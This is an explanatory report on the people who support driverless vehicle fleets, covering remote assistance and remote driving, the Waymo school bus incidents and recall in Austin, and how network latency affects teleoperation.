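# Human roles in the safety of remotely supervised autonomous vehicles

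## The people behind a driverless fleet

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that uses onboard sensors, computers and software to drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The company behind the vehicle still needs people. Some answer questions that the vehicle sends over a mobile data link, some talk to passengers, some fetch vehicles that cannot move, and some decide which streets the fleet may use. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

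Companies take the driver out of the vehicle because drivers get tired, distracted and drunk. People still help the vehicle remotely, but they often know less about its situation than a driver would. A driver sees the street directly, feels the car move and remembers the last few minutes of traffic. A remote assistant has many vehicles to look after, sees the street through images sent over a network, and usually joins once the vehicle has already met something odd. The assistant then moves on to another vehicle, perhaps in another city. How much these limits matter depends on what the vehicle can do safely without help.

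Much of the public evidence comes from letters between seven companies and Edward Markey, a US senator, who asked them in February 2026 how their remote staff work. Answering for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a remote specialist's failure to respond should not make a truck less safe, because the truck can carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro gave similar answers. Markey's staff were not persuaded, and in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) they pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant had given the car wrong information.

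### What the vehicle does on its own

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the on-board hardware and software that performs this whole task. On SAE's scale from 0 to 5, an ADS is Level 3, 4 or 5. Products that steer and brake but still need a person to watch the road are at lower levels.

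An ADS below Level 5 works only within its *operational design domain* (ODD), a set of conditions that may include road type, weather, speed and time of day. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote help as a way to get a driverless service past the limits of this domain, since no current system can handle every situation a human driver can.

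Driverless robotaxis run at Level 4. When something fails, a Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person who is ready to take over. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* on its own. SAE defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, since a car that stops in a fast lane may still be hit.

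SAE also distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS keeps driving. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Specialists disagree about exactly where advice becomes driving.

### Who does what

The remote assistant's job draws most of the public attention. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its assistants tacticians, and its letter to the senator describes a tool that shows them what the ADS's sensors pick up, including sound, and what the ADS plans to do next. Motional's agents get only the view outside the vehicle, with no cabin video or sound. Requests range from trivial to difficult. A Waymo assistant may check whether the last passenger left the car clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. At Motional, the vehicle stops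 and sends a proposed plan, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. All seven companies wrote that the ADS can reject unsafe advice.

A remote driver controls the vehicle directly. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive this way. According to Tesla's letter, operators may take over only after every other remedy has failed and only at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive faster than 10 mph.

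Companies mean different things by remote monitoring. Zoox tacticians monitor the fleet's robotaxis but give guidance only when the ADS requests it. Waymo's assistants do not watch vehicles between requests. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests for help. Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because people monitor effectively only when they know what they have to detect. Some researchers use the term *remote intervention* for what a person who spots trouble can do without driving: order a safe stop, release a waiting vehicle, sound the horn or switch the ADS off.

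Some fleets still keep a safety monitor in the vehicle. Monitors see the road directly and can intervene immediately, though how much they can do depends on where they sit and which controls they can reach. In spring 2026 most Tesla robotaxis had a safety driver in the front passenger seat, according to a press report reposted by techyes (2026), though that may have changed since. Motional's vehicles also typically ran with human supervision on board. Whether a person is on board matters when comparing safety records. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when nobody in the vehicle can correct a mistake.

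Dispatchers, and the software they oversee, send vehicles to riders, chargers and waiting places. These logistics decisions determine how much driving the fleet does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state's utilities regulator to find that 47.9% of Waymo's miles from July to September 2026 had no rider aboard. Cars stopped for remote assistance about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, so empty miles add to the assistants' work too.

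Rider support staff talk to passengers. They may be the first to hear that someone has fallen ill or wants to get out, and they can explain why the car has stopped. At Tesla, remote operators do this themselves over two-way audio and can also lock and unlock the doors.

After a crash, Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of its most senior remote assistants, speaks to the police and the rider, arranges towing, and gathers photographs, police reports and sensor logs for regulators. The car also sends an alert so that a person can confirm that a collision has happened. Waymo designed the car to pull over with or without that confirmation.

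If Motional's remote staff cannot get a vehicle moving, the company may send a field crew. The vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition until the crew arrives. Depots employ mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards, and Waymo says these workers far outnumber the remote assistants.

Managers don't see the trips, but they affect every one by setting the service area, the weather limits, the training and the number of people on each shift. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Earlier in the year, it had kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff, called tacticians, are too busy, and gives them more training when the service area grows.

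### One trip, from depot to drop-off

Take an imaginary robotaxi on a wet weekday evening. People can affect its safety at these points:

1. At the depot a technician cleans the sensors, checks the tyres and releases the car. A smeared lens or a missed fault goes out on the road with it.
2. A manager has already decided that the fleet may run in this much rain. If the rain gets heavier, someone may have to pause the service.
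3. The dispatch system sends the car, empty, across town to a rider. The rules for pick-up spots, which people wrote, decide whether the rider boards from the pavement or has to step into traffic.
4. Halfway through the ride, roadworks have closed a lane and a worker is waving cars through. The robotaxi stops and sends a request to a remote assistant. A correct answer gets it moving before a queue builds up behind it. A late answer leaves it standing in the road, and a wrong one could direct it towards the crew unless the ADS rejects the advice.
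5. The passenger, alarmed by the stop, calls rider support and asks to get out. The person on the line may have no view of the traffic beside the door.
6. The data link fails. Nobody can help now, and the ADS has to find a safe place to stop by itself. If the link does not come back, a field crew drives out.
7. Another car clips the bumper. A response specialist has to find out whether anyone is hurt and whether the robotaxi should stay where it is, and has to tell the police how to approach it.
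8. At the drop-off the passenger opens a door. Afterwards an assistant may check that the cabin is empty before the car moves away.

Most trips involve far less than this. In California, Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Few such figures are public, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene. The number of requests is probably much higher than the number of stops. Waymo wrote that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

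### How large the fleets are

Waymo's fleet has grown quickly. In February 2026 it had just over 3,000 vehicles in six cities and gave more than 400,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that by October it had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas. In September it gave roughly 357,000 rides a week in California alone, nearly as many as the whole service gave in February.

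The vehicles are unevenly spread. In September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean nearly doubling the October fleet in about ten weeks. At February's ratio of remote assistants to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need around 470 assistants on duty, though Waymo expects requests for assistance per mile to keep falling.

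The size of the other American fleets is harder to determine. Tesla, Zoox and Aurora did not give the senator a vehicle count, although Tesla has run its robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025.

### How the operators divide the work

The table sets out what the seven companies told the senator in February and March 2026.

| Operator | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | Division of work |
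|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | No; a tool can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, unused outside training | Assistants answer requests from a shared pool; a US team handles crashes and police |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | The same operators advise the vehicle, talk to riders and can take control |
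| Zoox | Several US centres | No | Tacticians monitor the fleet and answer requests |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Specialists answer requests from trucks |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | Agents approve or suggest plans; field crews attend stranded vehicles |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | Agents approve or suggest driving choices |
| Nuro | US centres | No | Assistants give limited, structured input |

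The labels for these roles can be misleading. Motional told the senator that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it also described "remote vehicle assistance" agents who do much the same job.

Waymo and Tesla differ more in how many jobs one person holds. Waymo assigns staff by the difficulty of the task. About half work in the Philippines through outside vendors, and the most complex cases go to the response team in the United States, which works from Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Specialists get more practice at hard cases this way, but an ordinary request that turns into an emergency has to be handed to someone else when time is short. Tesla's arrangement can avoid that handover, but one operator may have to calm a passenger, judge a street scene and then steer the car.

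Driverless trucking does not need some of these jobs. Aurora's trucks carry no passengers, so nobody has to look after riders, and the company's specialists work much like a freight dispatcher advising a driver about a closed road.

Remote driving has had more support in China. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service there, presented a system in 2020 that lets a person take over a vehicle over a 5G link when the ADS cannot handle a situation. Waymo told the senator that it has never used remote driving, and contrasted itself with other companies in both countries.

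Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own accounts. In 2025, however, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, spending several days at one of its sites and examining whether staff there were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them. The other six letters mention no comparable audit.

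## How a vehicle asks for remote advice and acts on the answer

In remote assistance, the ADS sends a request, a person looks at the scene and answers, and the ADS takes the answer into account as it drives. The exchange is short, usually taking seconds at Waymo. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent the right question, but the exchange went wrong and the car drove past the bus.

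### What sets off a request

In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said that its ADS contacts remote assistance in ambiguous situations where more context may help, even when it could confidently proceed. A *confirmation request* is a question of this kind, which asks a person to check the software's reading of a scene before the vehicle goes on. May Mobility's vehicles instead need a person's approval for choices outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. At Tesla, a rider can also start the exchange, and in some systems the remote person can too. Shi and colleagues count it as remote assistance when someone watching a vehicle notices a defect and switches the ADS off.

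The reasons vehicles request remote advice change as their software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after the company had improved how its vehicles change lanes and avoid objects, that share had fallen to about 6%.

The weak point is that a vehicle requests help only if its software detects its own uncertainty. An ADS can misread a scene, rate its reading as reliable and drive on without sending a request. Andrew Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends remote assistance partly on the grounds that a system that recognises the limits of its understanding is better than one that freezes or proceeds with unwarranted confidence. That is a good argument for requesting help, but it covers only the cases in which the software recognises its limits. Waymo's assistants do not watch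 vehicles between requests, so no assistant is watching when the software makes a confident mistake, and better training for assistants would not change that.

Engineers can catch more mistakes by making the ADS ask more often, but this also gives assistants more routine questions. A city-wide disturbance, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, can produce requests faster than people can answer them.

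### The wait for an answer

Software assigns the request to a person. At Waymo, it looks for an available assistant who has passed the certification test for that type of question. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving or keeps the vehicle stopped. Motional's vehicles have typically stopped or slowed to a crawl by this point. In *Fleet response*, a 2024 description of the process, Waymo explained that its ADS keeps using whatever information it has, because the scene may change in a way that resolves the question or requires a different response.

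Delay can also make the answer out of date. A gap in the traffic may close while the assistant is approving the maneuver. Network latency adds a fraction of a second, but most of the remaining delay is the time the assistant takes to read the scene, so a faster connection would not remove the problem. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality. If so, safety depends on how well the ADS checks the answer when it arrives.

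### What the assistant sees and can say

A Waymo assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives around it. The assistant can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

Video is better evidence than the drawing because it lets a person judge the scene afresh. The drawing comes from the ADS's perception software, so if that software has missed a sign or put a pedestrian in the wrong place, the drawing contains the same mistake. An assistant who relies on it may confirm an error they could otherwise have caught. Shi and colleagues distinguish between a person who perceives the surroundings independently of the ADS and one who works from objects the ADS has already detected.

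The simplest answer is yes or no. Other answers give more information. In an example from Waymo, the ADS asks which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site, and the assistant's reply indirectly influences the car's path. An assistant can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the car to evaluate. In some systems, the assistant enters a series of points and the software joins them into a line.

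A yes-or-no answer is quick, but it doesn't include the assistant's reasons or confidence. It also works badly for two-part questions. If the question is whether an object is a bus with its lights flashing, "no" may mean that the object is not a bus or that its lights are off. A lane choice is good only while the lane stays clear. A proposed path is the most demanding answer for the assistant, who has to notice every kerb, cable and person along it from camera images.

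### The check, and the end of the exchange

Before moving, the ADS compares the advice with what its sensors detect. In Miller's example of the cones, an operator reports that the left lane is open, and the ADS checks whether it has a clear view of that lane and whether anything is in it. The car goes if the advice and sensor data agree; otherwise, the ADS can request advice again or stay where it is. May Mobility's ADS can also adjust or delay a suggestion.

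In a filmed example that Waymo gave the senator, an assistant suggested a route, and the ADS waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter that space. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

The ADS can easily check for a cyclist because its sensors can track solid objects. It has much less information for checking an answer about meaning, such as what a hand signal or a flashing light requires. It sent the request because its own interpretation was uncertain, so that interpretation is a poor basis for overruling the answer.

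If the car proceeds, the assistant returns to the pool and takes a request from another vehicle. If it cannot proceed, it stays put until the scene changes or roadside staff collect it. An assistant who has moved on may never see how the advice turned out, and the companies rely on later review to find mistakes. Waymo logs every interaction and checks a sample. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they have retrained. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for its agents to practise on. Motional may also train its software on path plans that people have reviewed, so a mistake the reviewers miss could end up in the ADS.

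### Where advice becomes driving

An answer can be a single word or a complete path, which makes it hard to say when a person has stopped advising and started driving. Shi and colleagues propose a test based on how the vehicle processes the person's input.

An automated driving system (ADS) can be divided into three stages. At the *sense* stage, software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go. At the *plan* stage, it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, works out a collision-free path and sets the speed along it. At the *act* stage, it controls the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan. If the vehicle processes a person's input at the sense or plan stage, the person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes directly to the controllers or actuators at the act stage, the person is driving remotely.

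Whether a person passes the test for a remote assistant does not depend on their equipment. Suppose that an ADS has classified a shadow as an obstacle and needs to know whether the vehicle can drive over it. A person with a steering wheel could answer by steering across the shadow on the screen. If the software took this to mean "not an obstacle" and sent no steering command to the wheels, the person would still be an assistant. The test also covers the "technical supervisor" whom German law requires for Level 4 vehicles. Shi and colleagues class this person as a remote assistant because the vehicle must remain able to verify and refuse the supervisor's proposals.

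Most of the answers described above are easy to classify by stage. A yes or no about an object enters at the sense stage, a lane choice or a path enters at the plan stage, and a Tesla operator's direct control enters at the act stage. Waymo's tool for creeping a stopped car off a fast road at fixed steering angles is harder to classify. Using it is driving if the ADS passes the specialist's prompt straight to the controls, but not if the ADS treats the prompt as a plan it can reject.

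Advice can be dangerous even when it clearly counts as assistance. Shi and colleagues warn that an assistant can take a vehicle outside its ODD by directing it into an area that the ADS would not have entered based on its own information. In their example, the ADS detects an object, but the assistant tells it that the area is drivable, so it ignores the object and proceeds. Inside the ODD, the assistant can approve a manoeuvre and leave the rest to the ADS, but outside it the ADS's collision avoidance is no longer reliable, so the assistant has to monitor the vehicle continuously.

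It is not clear that companies provide this monitoring. May Mobility's agents approve choices that could take a vehicle beyond its pre-approved behaviour. In one of Waymo's examples from 2024, a car had to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The ADS did not normally drive across private driveways, and an assistant's guidance helped it make more room. A driveway may be within the ODD, and the ADS may detect obstacles there as well as on the road. But an assistant who returns to the pool after a few seconds cannot keep watching a vehicle that has left its ODD, and none of the seven companies told the senator how an assistant would know that a vehicle had left it.

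### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The known facts about the Austin incident come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were extended from the driver's side. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody inside was coming the other way in the left through-lane.

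The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The ADS sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, in the right eastbound lane. Then a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

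The exchange went well until the assistant answered. The ADS had stopped when several human drivers had not, and it had asked about the fact that mattered. But the assistant's answer was false, and the ADS acted on it. Nobody was in the car to correct the mistake.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, whereas the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a picture one second old would probably have shown them too. The image may have been unclear, the assistant may have misread the question, or the bus may have looked inactive because four cars had already driven past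 it.

The NTSB's investigation is still open, with Waymo and the Austin school district as parties. It also covers similar incidents in the city, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The board intends to issue safety recommendations, which are not binding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years and is a persistent critic of how the industry describes remote assistance.

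### The violations that began in the software

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous September, and the company traced those cases to a different cause. It described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's ADS includes features that keep it from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

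In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

This explanation does not involve remote assistants. If it is complete, these were confident mistakes of the kind described earlier, in which the software reached a firm but wrong conclusion and no person had a chance to correct it.

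In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses. It also asked for the criteria the ADS or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed, and for video of any remote assistance in the incidents.

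Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles so that it no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for the school bus. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused to suspend the service and said it believed its recent software changes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

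The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall has solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query replaced the earlier investigation, and that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It has not yet reached a finding on either question.

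Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected. Koopman notes that most early reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

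Wrong human answers may account for some of the later incidents, and remaining software faults for others. So far the NTSB has described a wrong answer only in the 12 January case, which is not enough evidence to blame assistants for the rest. The two causes are related, however. The November fix was meant to keep the car still for a school bus with active signals. When the assistant answered that there was no such bus, the condition for waiting no longer held, so even a correctly repaired ADS could have driven on.

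### Whether the ADS rejects unsafe advice

Senator Markey's staff took the Austin incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that an ADS rejects unsafe advice. A Waymo car did accept advice that it should have refused. How much the incident counts against the general claim depends on the kind of advice, and the companies did not all make the same promise.

In its most specific promise, Waymo wrote that it designed the ADS to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe in real-time conditions, and that it tests this in every software release. But the Austin assistant supplied a fact about the scene rather than suggesting a path, and the ADS then planned its own. Drivers have to wait for a school bus because a child may run out from behind it, and the sensors cannot detect a child who has not yet appeared. A check of the path for obstacles may well have found nothing wrong.

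Waymo stressed in the recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding collisions kept working while its cars passed the buses. These systems reduce the risk to a child, but the rule is still needed because a child may make a mistake that leaves a car no time to avoid a collision.

Zoox made a broader promise, writing that its robotaxi would not act on any guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro wrote that its system overrides input that could create a risk to safety. If Waymo's ADS had met Zoox's standard, the car would have stayed where it was, because the "No" conflicted with the lights and stop arms in front of it. To detect that conflict, though, the ADS would have needed more confidence in its classification of the scene than it had when it asked for help. The Austin case does not test Zoox's or Nuro's software, but the same difficulty applies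 to any system that asks a person to interpret a scene, because no ADS can reject every false answer to a question it cannot settle itself.

The companies could narrow the gap by guarding more carefully against a false "no" about a school bus, which may put a child at risk, than against a false "yes", which makes the car wait needlessly. An ADS could accept a "yes" at once but require a second assistant to confirm a "no", or stay put for as long as its own cameras still detected what looked like flashing lights. Either rule would mean more work for assistants and longer stops in traffic.

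Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the checks work in ordinary service. None of the seven companies told the senator how often its ADS had rejected advice, or how often it had accepted wrong advice. Motional reported no crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo declined to describe such events, saying the details were confidential.

### Is the assistant driving?

Waymo sums up its position as "advice, not control", because the ADS steers, brakes and watches for hazards throughout the exchange, whether or not anyone answers. The assistant is never responsible for avoiding a collision and has no pedal or wheel with which to do so. A driver who looks away for five seconds in traffic may kill someone, whereas an assistant who does so will usually just answer late. Waymo also says the TÜV SÜD audit confirmed that its programme follows the industry's best practice for remote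 assistance. Miller, who supports Waymo's view, compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who help a pilot through a difficult situation but do not fly the plane.

Koopman thinks this answers the wrong question. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written after a Senate hearing in February 2026, he points out that being in charge of the dynamic driving task is not the same as performing all of it. If the ADS cannot tell the colour of a traffic light and a person supplies it, the person has completed part of the task. Koopman writes that this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. At the hearing, Waymo described the human contribution as just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level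 2, where a person shares the driving, for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, and then return to Level 4.

Both sides can cite the SAE standard. It defines remote driving as performing "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time, and that task includes recognising and classifying objects. A person who tells a car whether there is a school bus in front of it therefore seems to fit the definitions of both remote driving and remote assistance.

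Waymo is right about Austin under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, because the answer entered at the sense stage and the ADS did the driving. But their test identifies who controlled the wheels, while Koopman is concerned with whose judgment decided what the car did. He has the stronger argument on that point, because the car in Austin was standing still and moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. His comparison with Level 2 is less convincing, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and be ready to intervene, and a Waymo assistant does neither.

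Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that the label given to a person "assisting" the software matters less than who can be held to account when that person contributes to harm. He does not want to abolish remote help, and in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) he expected people to stay involved for the rest of this decade and probably through the next. He objects in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that the companies' letters stress the computer's responsibility in a way that implies remote staff have no responsibility for safety.

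The Austin incident supports Koopman on this point. Someone whose answer can send a stopped car past a school bus has a safety job, whatever the job title, and the company has to train and check that person accordingly. Koopman goes further in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calling the safety case for occasional driving hints "fundamentally broken". One wrong answer is not enough evidence for that broader claim, and Waymo has not published how often its assistants answer wrongly.

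## Driving a vehicle from a distance

A remote driver has to respond to whatever happens on the road from one second to the next, whereas in remote assistance the ADS still does this after it receives advice. The remote driver sees the road on a screen with a delay, cannot feel the car move and depends on a mobile connection that may fail.

A remotely driven vehicle does not need an ADS. Elmo and Vay, two European companies, have drivers control ordinary-looking cars from a station with a steering wheel and pedals. Robotaxi companies are more interested in using remote driving to move a car when its ADS cannot.

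### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a ball rolls into the road in front of a remotely driven car. A camera filming 30 frames a second captures it up to 33 milliseconds later. Raw video is too large for a mobile connection, so a computer in the car compresses the frame and sends it over the network in packets. The station's computer puts the packets back together, decodes the picture and displays it. The driver notices the ball, decides to brake and presses the pedal. The pedal position travels back over the network to the car's controller, which applies the brakes.

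Every stage takes time, and some also reduce image quality. When the network slows down, the software usually compresses the video more to keep it playing, and the blur can hide a thin chain or a low kerb. Lost packets leave gaps in the image or freeze it unless the software resends them, which adds delay. A frozen image is dangerous because it looks like a street where nothing is moving.

The delay also varies from moment to moment, which engineers call *jitter*. A driver can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is always 200 milliseconds, but not if it swings between 100 and 400. According to *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), earlier experiments indicate that remote driving works better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one, and 4G networks often produce the variable kind. Software can smooth jitter by holding back early video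 frames until the late ones arrive, but the driver then sees everything later.

*One-way latency* is the delay in a single direction, such as from the camera to the screen. The *full loop* runs from an event at the vehicle to the vehicle's response, so it includes the delay in both directions, the driver's reaction time and the time the steering or brakes take to act. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports measured delays of about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 milliseconds back, so quoting only the second figure would leave out three quarters of the link delay.

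The vehicle's own machinery can also delay its response to a remote driver. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. Most of it came from the vehicle's steering and control system, so a faster network would not have removed it.

Delay also makes steering unstable. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it further. By the time the screen shows the first movement, the car has turned too far. The driver's correction also comes too late, and the car starts to weave.

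### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a car covers before anything can change is its speed multiplied by the delay:

*distance = speed × delay*

In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, a common urban speed limit in Europe.

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
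| 20 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |

The driver's reaction time adds to the delay from the link. If the driver takes one second to react, and the link takes 300 milliseconds one way and 100 the other, a car at 50 km/h travels 19.4 metres before it begins to brake. The link accounts for 5.6 metres of this, and a driver in the car with the same reaction time would also have travelled the rest. At 10 mph the total is 6.3 metres, with 1.8 from the link.

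A link that is tolerable in a car park may therefore be unacceptable on a main road, and a latency limit means little unless it specifies a speed. The 5G researchers considered their system safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle travels 4.2 metres during a 750-millisecond delay, the same distance as in 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h. The researchers judged the 20 km/h threshold from a few minutes of steering data and did not test how often people crashed above and below it.

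### What people can do with a delay

A delay of 300 milliseconds is often cited in this debate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey used it as the point at which remote driving can become dangerous, citing a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues subtitled "Sure, but latency matters". The figure is better treated as a warning sign than as a strict limit, because a driver's difficulty also depends on the speed, the road and how much the delay varies.

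Experimenters have since tested longer delays. The researchers who measured 300 and 100 milliseconds gave their operators a gaming wheel, pedals and live video from the vehicle, and compared a system based on a neural network with direct remote control. They also raised the command delay to 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds, for a combined delay in both directions of up to 800 milliseconds. Before these tests, they ran simulations in which a simple control formula replaced the human operator. The formula gives a consistent baseline but cannot anticipate, adapt or hesitate as a person does, so the tests with people are the better guide to real driving. Those tests did not separate the effect of delay from that of lost packets.

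In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), each participant steered a mobile robot along the same route at six delays, from zero to 500 milliseconds, while researchers recorded the robot's path and the participant's brain activity. Testing the same people at every delay keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison. But participants practised only without a delay, so the results apply more to newcomers than to people who have worked with a slow link for months. The robot's test route also had no traffic.

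*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports that remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience had significantly more interventions, mainly because they braked late for traffic signs or were impatient with other road users. Harsh braking was among the most common problems, and drivers found it hard to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists. More experienced drivers drove more defensively.

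This is difficult for a company that uses remote driving only as a last resort. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, an operator would have to drive for more than 12 hours to cover 200 km, which is about 750 takeovers of one minute each. Tesla may give its operators this practice in training, but an operator who rarely drives is likely to stay a beginner for a long time.

### The companies' latency figures

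Markey's staff asked the companies for average and worst-case latency. The table shows the figures his office published. The averages are one-way, and a dash means the office gave no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
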